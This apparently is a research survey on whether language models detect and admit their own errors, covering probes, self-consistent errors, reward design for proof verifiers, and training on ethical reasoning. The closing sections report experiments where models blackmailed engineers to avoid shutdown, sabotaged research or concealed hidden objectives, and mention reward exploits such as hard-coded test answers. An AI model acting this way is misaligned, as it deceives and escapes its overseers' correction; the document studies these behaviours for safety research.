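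Like other truth probes, these may track how likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in the probes' training data, and the tested model might never have given many of them. The tested model's own mistakes, however, were all answers to which it assigned a high probability. Yang and Jia partly address this problem by showing that the probe predicts retraction much better than the model's uncertainty does.

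The researchers also used a method called *steering* to test whether the direction found in the activations affects behaviour. They averaged the activations at the last token of right answers and subtracted the same average for wrong answers. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations of a new answer made the models retract almost no answers. Subtracting it made them retract more than 70% of all answers.

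That last figure includes right answers, so it doesn't show better error detection. Yang and Jia report the share of wrong answers retracted and the share of retractions that were justified. If half the answers were wrong, as they intended and their figures imply, these two numbers give the false-alarm rate. The table shows this rate for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
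|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.8% | 2.8% |
| "is" added after the answer | 57.4% | 12.1% |
| "is" added, and steering towards disbelief | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Steering only where a separate probe judges the answer wrong | 74% | About 17% |
| Fine-tuned to confirm or reject its answers | 84.5% | 23.6% |

The second row shows that Llama often missed an error because it had stopped writing. Without the added "is", Llama ended its reply or sentence right after 74% of these answers. With it, Llama had to say something about the person, which often exposed the conflict. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and Olmo rarely stopped there and retracted even less, and adding "is" didn't help Llama with celebrities' children.

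Steering every answer made the model retract nearly all of them and removed almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steering was useful only when a separate probe selected where to apply it, and in that case the probe detected the errors.

For fine-tuning, Yang and Jia added "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" to training examples. The model's false alarms rose along with its hits, so some of the improvement came from retracting more answers overall, right or wrong. The gain was clearer on the celebrity questions, where hits rose from 15% to 90% and false alarms from about 4% to 10%. The original probes also matched the truth better after fine-tuning, which supports Yang and Jia's view that the training changed more than the wording of the replies. But the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

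Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" in their chains of thought. The low retraction rates they found therefore apply to small models that answer without reasoning first. In a preliminary test on school mathematics, they steered Llama towards disbelief at the token where it had made a mistake, and it then reached the right answer in 20% of cases.

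### Confidence before and after the answer

Whether a model's stated confidence helps to find its errors depends on where that confidence comes from. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a distinction from neuroscience.

*First-order confidence* comes from the same signal that selected the answer. Suppose a model is asked to name the lightest widely used structural metal, and gives a probability of 0.5 to aluminium, 0.3 to magnesium (the right answer) and 0.2 to titanium. Under greedy decoding, where a model always writes the most probable token, it answers "aluminium". If it then reviews its answer using the same probabilities, aluminium still comes first.

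A purely first-order system has some basis for detecting errors, since a probability of 0.5 is a warning that its answer may be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues say it has none, but in their own data, the probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's stated confidence (0.74). However, such a system can't prefer a different answer to the one it gave.

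*Second-order confidence* comes from a partly independent evaluation of the finished answer. The researchers compare it to recognition, as when someone who can't recall a name still knows that a suggested name is wrong. After reading the question together with its answer, "aluminium", the model might now favour magnesium, and could then reject its answer and improve it.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It was then shown each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. When asked to check its first answers, the model identified 32% of the wrong ones as wrong and mistakenly rejected 2% of the right ones.

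Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers it had not produced, even plausible ones, than its own. This could happen without any bias towards its own answers, because its mistakes were the answers it had rated most probable, and those were likely to be harder to reject whoever proposed them.

The evidence for a second signal comes mainly from the wrong answers. Among these, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74). A linear probe predicted rejection better than either (0.96 in one analysis and 0.89 in another). The probe read activations at the line break after the answer, which the model processes before the instruction to check, so the verdict was largely determined by then.

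A patching experiment supported this. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe weakly predicted which new answers would be right (0.61), and did better on Qwen2.5 7B (0.77). Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted this.

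These results show that a model can evaluate an answer using more than the probabilities that produced it. They don't show that Gemma disbelieved the 68% of wrong answers it confirmed. The probe predicted Gemma's verdict, and most of its scores for the errors Gemma missed indicated approval. Yang and Jia's probes behaved similarly. In both studies, the activations after an answer predicted the model's verdict better than they predicted whether the model had missed an error.

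### Errors that come out the same every time

Earlier work had given more reason to expect that models encode right answers even when they output wrong ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then used a probe on the models' activations to pick the answer most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. The gains were large, for example, on questions where a model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The activations could therefore distinguish the right answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one.

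But this method can't help if the right answer never appears among the samples. Orgad and colleagues' probes were also much worse at identifying cases where a model kept giving the same wrong answer (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67) than cases where it gave many different answers (0.84 to 0.90). The probes transferred poorly between kinds of task, rarely doing better than the output probabilities.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that models repeat. They compared a model's greedy answer to a question with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called a mistake a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. One model always named aluminium as the lightest structural metal, a claim that also appears on blogs. Another example was the answer "new moon" to a question that described a full moon.

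Many methods of detecting errors assume that a model will contradict itself when it doesn't know the answer. One of them, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

| Question | Answers | Entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia | Canberra (15) | 0 | Right |
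| The lightest structural metal | Aluminium (15) | 0 | Wrong |
| The year of an obscure treaty | 1782 (8), 1783 (4), 1786 (3) | 1.01 | Wrong |

A detector that flags high entropy will catch the mistake about the treaty, but no threshold will let it distinguish the aluminium answer from the Canberra answer.

Tan and colleagues tested this method and three others on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across them.

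| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it measures variation between samples and these errors have none. Some right answers do vary, so its score can fall below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't rely on disagreement between samples and still did worse on these errors.

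Among the Qwen and Llama models tested, which had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors made by the larger models.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. They give the answer to a second model, train a probe on that model's activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The idea is that different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on science questions, Llama 3.1 70B repeated 16% and Qwen2.5 14B repeated 29%. These figures count an error as shared only if the second model also made it in every sample, so they understate how often both models would give the same wrong answer.

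Using Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88 on science and from 0.87 to 0.95 on trivia. Some of this gain must come from the second model's broader knowledge, since it is ten times as large. A Llama with only 3 billion parameters raised the scores by about 0.02, which is better evidence that a second model helps even when it is weaker than the first.

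### Where training has been most uniform

A self-consistent error resembles an endorsed conclusion that is false. This suggests that checking a model's consistency and confidence is least likely to reveal errors where training was most uniform. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested it by varying how uniformly the training data supported a false claim.

Disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal a false answer when more of the training text gives that answer. Suppose 70% of the relevant training text gives a false answer, 30% gives the right one, and the model reproduces these proportions. The chance that 15 independent samples all give the false answer is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%, so the samples will nearly always disagree. If 99% of the text gives the false answer, the chance is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. In the second case, the model is more consistent and assigns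 a higher probability to the same false answer.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that existing detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models can detect errors they learned in training. It reports controlled experiments on spurious correlations, which are patterns in training data that don't reflect a real connection. The resulting errors often came with high confidence, were hard to detect from the models' confidence or with probes, and persisted in larger models. Fine-tuning the models to refuse questions they couldn't answer didn't remove the errors.

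*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained on human preferences gave ten sampled answers with the same meaning on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, sampling could not separate right answers from wrong ones, while the spread of probabilities over individual tokens still separated them slightly (AUROC 0.60). In the paper's comparison of training stages, the share of questions with a single answer rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training can thus remove disagreement between samples, but 4% is so far below 40% that the size of the effect must depend heavily on the model or the test.

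Second-order confidence might be more reliable because it draws on more than the probability of the answer, but it still depends on what the model has learned. Yang and Jia could study failures to retract only because their models gave the right facts when asked in another way. If training had taught a model the same falsehood however the question was asked, that falsehood would probably never enter their test, since the model's replies to the checking questions would agree with it. This seems roughly true of Slocum and colleagues' models, which defended implanted claims in debate. A second model can contradict the falsehood, provided that its own training didn't teach it the same one.

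## Rewarding the final answer and rewarding the search for faults

Unlike Sun and colleagues, other researchers have trained models themselves and varied the reward. Some rewarded only the final answer, while others also rewarded sound reasoning or finding faults in a proof.

### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) started with small chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, that had not yet had this kind of reinforcement learning. They trained the model separately on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating a matrix or finding the shortest path through a grid, with 20,000 examples per task. The model wrote a chain of reasoning and then an answer, and a program scored only the answer.

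The researchers measured the reasoning in two ways. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its chain. They cut the chain off after its first *k* tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability *p*ₖ that it gave to the answer it had reached with the full chain of *T* tokens. They then compared each *p*ₖ with the probability after the full chain, *p*_T:

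CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing any reasoning, and this never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last line and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms).

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the chain of reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out what answer the reasoning led to, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scored 1 if the two replies agreed and 0 if they didn't.

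Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A chain of reasoning with a false step that leads to a wrong answer can score well on both.

Training generally made the answers more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its whole chain, copying the placeholder from the prompt's description of the format.

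Yu and colleagues also trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. If a model can learn a task without reasoning, an outcome reward does not favor reasoning that contributes to the answer.

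Harder tasks can have the opposite effect. CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These results are consistent with the argument that rewarding right answers can indirectly encourage sound reasoning, at least where a model has no easier way to get the answers.

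Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini before the reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved with more solutions. The other was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could exploit the SR reward by restating the question in its chain, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring.

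The researchers didn't ask any of these models to judge a solution. Their experiments show that an outcome reward can leave a model's written reasoning unused, but they don't show that the reward makes the model worse at finding errors.

### Right answers from flawed solutions

On harder problems, models trained with outcome rewards write long and detailed solutions, but many of these don't establish the answer. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check two such models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those (39.7% of all solutions). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and none of their solutions were sound.

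The standard was strict, since a single unjustified step made a solution unsound. Olympiad problems are also a severe test, because a solver can often guess the answer from small cases, and the proof is the difficult part.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions into six types. Some generalized from a few tested cases. Others relied on a numerical coincidence, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In another type, called a *miracle step*, the right expression appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

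To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model may therefore have remembered some answers from its training text and attached them to failed derivations. The researchers say this evidence is only correlational.

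Leading models of 2025 were also tested on 32 problems, chosen because a small model had solved them only by flawed reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer through flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

These counts can't show that outcome rewards cause the flaws, because they include no model trained with a different reward. In a further experiment, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for the same number of steps and changed only the reward. One copy received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *rubric reward model* scored the other copy's solutions from 0 to 10, using a rubric, or list of requirements, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. A rubric might require a solution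 to check the conditions for an operation, for instance that a divisor isn't zero.

The researchers sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The copy trained on answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the copy trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed derivations.

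This is good evidence that the reward affects how soundly a model argues. The size of the effect is less certain, because Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. A comparison with human judgements found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. But with 1,024 attempts, an unsolved problem counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly accepts just one flawed solution.

The rubrics also helped find flaws. On right answers with flawed reasoning, the rubric reward model reached an F1 score of 0.69. A model of the same size that had only a description of the six types scored 0.55, and a process reward model scored 0.38. But the rubric reward model was also trained for this task, so the rubrics may not explain its whole lead.

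### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to find faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made fault-finding the aim of training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier to judge proofs, then used it to train a *generator*, a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0.

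The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that describes any faults, and gives a score *s′*. If the experts' score is *s*, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

provided that its reply has the required format. If it gives 0.5 to a proof that the experts scored 0, it earns 0.5.

This reward ignores the content of the analysis. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error, but marks a valid induction step as wrong and gives the proof 0, earns the full reward of 1. An outcome reward for solving problems has the same weakness, except that it checks the final answer instead of the score.

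To deal with invented faults, the experts also graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, the right score with a worthless analysis now earns nothing. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one.

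On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier had been trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise may reflect quirks in how the meta-verifier grades. The accuracy of the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed the same. Meta-verification therefore seems to have made the verifier's reasons more reliable without making it better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones.

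### What the generator earns by admitting an error

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

R = 0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta. R_score now measures how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the grade for the generator's self-analysis. A reply in the wrong format gets zero reward.

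The table gives the total reward when the format is right and the self-analysis gets full marks. In practice, an assessment far from the verifier's would probably lose marks for its analysis too.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores it 0 | Generator scores it 0.5 | Generator scores it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

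A generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it labels its incorrect proof as wrong, and 0 if it labels that proof as correct. It receives 1 if its proof is correct and it labels it as correct. Reporting a fault therefore raises the reward a little, but fixing the fault before replying raises it much more.

The reward doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. If the analysis gets full marks, the second term is worth 0.144 on average when the generator calls the proof correct, 0.12 when it gives the proof a score of 0.5, and 0.096 when it calls the proof wrong. Calling the proof correct gives the highest expected reward whenever the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

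As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers had the verifier write several independent analyses of each new proof. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were each upheld by a majority of meta-verifications, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs were sent to human experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

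### Who graded the proofs

The best-known results come from a search that used a great deal of computation. For each problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then used the analyses to revise the most promising proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proof.

| Test | Grader | Result |
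|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points (the best human score was 90) |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO model on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school contest | DeepSeek's own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
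| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | DeepSeek's own verifier | Scores rose with repeated revision |

The last two rows are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's model was trained to get high scores from the verifier that graded it. GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison on the 91 problems is biased in favour of DeepSeek's model.

The expert grades show that the whole system can produce correct proofs of difficult problems. They are weaker evidence of how well the verifier works on its own, because the main results don't include its hit rate or false-alarm rate. The researchers report that the generator usually identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it hadn't fully solved, and that the proofs of solved problems passed all 64 checks. But they don't compare the model with a version trained only on final answers, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from training it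 to find faults.

### What rewarding the reasons adds

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing measurements in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a verifier for university-level proofs on about 2,000 expert annotations and tested it as they added each part of the method. Their meta-verifier could compare the verifier's reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof, so its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

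The table gives results on 94 proofs that the verifier hadn't trained on. Rows three to six each add a change to the row above.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected (hit rate) | Sound proofs rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 35-billion-parameter model | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% |
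| More difficult proofs, marked by experts | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| Repaired proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 85.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 80.0% | 36.8% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model reject more proofs, both valid and flawed. Adding a reward for the reasons raised the share of flawed proofs it caught by about 5 points, without making it reject more valid ones. This is better than Shao and colleagues' result, in which the accuracy of the scores did not change, but with 94 proofs the gain amounts to only a few cases.

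Adding repaired proofs made a larger difference. Experts had concentrated on difficult proofs, most of which were flawed, so training on more of them made the verifier too ready to reject. The researchers had models correct about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the results as sound examples. The false alarm rate fell by almost 25 points, while the hit rate fell by less than 3. A developer who tracked only the hit rate would have kept the earlier verifier, which rejected more than two-fifths of the sound proofs.

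The same research includes a larger test of existing models on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for the right reasons. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 37.9% and 35.0%. However, Claude rejected only about 4% of the sound proofs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a sound proof, it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission as an error.

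Skill at writing proofs partly carried over to judging them. Among 11 models tested on the same problems for both tasks, the better provers usually rejected more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to reject more sound proofs, so proving skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with a score that combines rejecting flawed proofs and accepting sound ones. Strong provers may therefore seem better at detecting errors partly because they apply a stricter standard of proof.

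### Training a model to admit its errors

A model that can detect an error may still deny it when a user asks. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, then tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective. They used 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer in half of the 770 training conversations. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

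In the tests, the model did long tasks under a system prompt that gave it an objective and told it not to reveal it. While booking travel, for example, it had to choose only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. When the researchers questioned the original GPT-4.1, it always denied having a hidden objective (an F1 score of 0). The trained model almost always admitted it (an F1 score of 0.98) and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

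The training mainly made the model more likely to report information it already had when it was under pressure to conceal it. It did not need to teach the model to recognise the factual mistakes, since the original model's admissions on similar questions were already 99% accurate in a related check. The secret objective was also in the model's prompt, so the model only had to report an instruction it could read.

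The researchers think the trained model's weaker obedience to system prompts contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The model followed a system prompt over a conflicting user request in 61% of cases, down from 72%, and admitting the objective meant disobeying the system prompt.

Li and colleagues also separated admitting an error from detecting one. They chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one copy to call that answer false, which was accurate, and another to call it true, which matched what the model seemed to believe. Training the model to call the answer false mostly failed to make it admit hidden objectives. Training it to call the answer true largely succeeded, even though this taught it to confirm wrong answers.

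This training therefore seems to strengthen the link between what a model believes and what it reports. It could help when the model detects an error but conceals it. But if the model believes a false conclusion it was trained to reproduce, its honest answer to "Was that true?" is yes.

### Other subjects, and errors the verifier shares

None of the mathematical experiments tested whether a model trained to find faults in proofs also finds them in medical advice or a legal argument. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest trying their rubrics on computer code, where a program can pass its tests by printing hard-coded answers. Kong and colleagues' verifier may not even have been tested on new problems, since it could have trained on other proofs for the same problems.

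Mathematics also suits this training unusually well. A proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, and experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. In a scientific paper, the fault may lie in how the researchers collected the data, and the text may not show it. Some general habits, such as looking for unstated conditions, could still transfer to other fields. Li and colleagues found transfer between very different settings, from school questions to secret objectives, but only in the model's tendency to disclose information it already had.

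The other difficulty is that the reward discourages the generator from reporting errors that its verifier misses, just as an evaluator with mistaken beliefs rewards a model for repeating them. Suppose DeepSeek's verifier gives a score of 1 to a proof with a subtle flaw, and the generator detects the flaw but can't repair it. If the generator labels the proof correct, its reward is up to 1. If it labels the proof wrong, its reward is at most 0.76, and less if the meta-verifier also misses the flaw.

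Repeated checks help only with faults that the verifier sometimes finds. If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a fault on each independent attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of detecting that fault at least once in 64 attempts. But if it always accepts the false step, it will accept the proof all 64 times. DeepSeek's automatic procedure would then label the proof correct and use it to train the next verifier, which could make the mistake harder to remove.

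One way to address this is to take part of the training signal from something that doesn't share the model's mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for ordinary written proofs step by step, using Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and doesn't accept a step just because it looks familiar. But a person or model still has to translate the written argument into Lean's language, and a mistranslated claim can have a valid formal proof. Lean also couldn't confirm that a particular pendulum's swing is small enough for the pendulum formula to apply, even though it could confirm a derivation of the formula from the assumption that the swing is small.

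## Teaching ethical conclusions with and without reasons

No program can check whether blackmail is wrong, as Lean can check whether a proof follows from its axioms, but developers still train models to state and act on many ethical conclusions. A model can detect some errors in ethical reasoning much as it would in any other subject. Examples are a false claim about what a medicine does and a rule that the writer applies to strangers but not to friends. Errors in the principles themselves are harder to study, because measuring how often a model detects them requires first deciding which principles are wrong, and people disagree about that.

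Knowing the reason for a principle ought to make it easier to see where the principle fails. Someone who has learned only "never break a confidence" has no basis for making an exception when keeping a secret would get somebody hurt, but knowing that the rule protects people would give them one. Two studies from May 2026 taught models reasons along with conclusions, but both measured the models' behavior, not whether they could find mistakes in what they had learned.

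### Refusing, and explaining the refusal

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three staged dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate started at 22%.

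The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty about the right thing to do, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The new responses discussed ethics and values at greater length, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

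Two published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing vessels could sabotage a rival system. It considers the vessels' safety at length, then declines in a sentence or two because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might have unpredictable results. In the other, an assistant could falsify performance data to keep its position. It lists its obligations, says its managers' metric is plainly inadequate, and decides to tell them so through the proper channels.

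In the most efficient training data, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant faces no temptations. One user, who protects a regional power grid from cyberattacks, wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. It suggests letting automated defences act at once when their effects are small and easy to reverse, but requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

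| Training data | Size | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | Not stated | 19% |

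Training on advice also transferred better. The model trained this way did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on staged dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who tested it only on the dilemmas would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

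### What changed besides the reasons

The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers sampled new responses instead of adding explanations to the old ones, so the tone, the care taken and the plan of action may also have changed. Their instructions called for deference and openness as well as reflection. Both published transcripts contain reasons, so the comparison is between less and more reasoning about ethics. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the result, since repeating some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar figures.

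The last row of the table is harder to explain by the presence of reasons alone. To make the advice data, Claude first answered each user under a system prompt that contained the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. The first drafts were also advice on ethical dilemmas, so they presumably gave reasons, yet training on them left misconduct at 19%. Either the quality of the reasons mattered, or the rewriting improved something else.

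A cleaner experiment would start with the rewritten advice and change only the explanations. One model would train on the full text, a second on the recommendations alone, and a third on the same recommendations with equally fluent explanations that don't support them. If the third model behaved as well as the first, the content of the reasons would not have mattered.

Anthropic also wrote the constitution, generated the training data with its own models and graded the results with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may not get the same results. As a precaution, they experimented on models pretrained before the dilemmas were published, so the pretraining data can't have included them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, also a developer's informal write-up about its own model, adapts the approach to Gemini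 3 Flash and reports that chats demonstrating a trait instilled it robustly, even in unfamiliar settings.

One failed attempt shows how a grader can be wrong about ethics. The researchers tried choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to reward Claude during training. This worked even less well than filtering only for good conduct, and they suspect that the preference model's scores were a poor guide to proper behaviour in such situations. They could recognise the failure because they had already decided that blackmail and sabotage were wrong, but they would have had no such warning on a question where they were unsure or mistaken.

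### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, much as Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts. A large set of these documents, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the models applied something from the documents to a situation the documents didn't describe.

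Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting it. They measured how well each of their experimental models recalled the text, how well it answered open questions about its values, and how often it attempted blackmail. Models that recalled more of the text also gave better answers and attempted blackmail less often. The researchers concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

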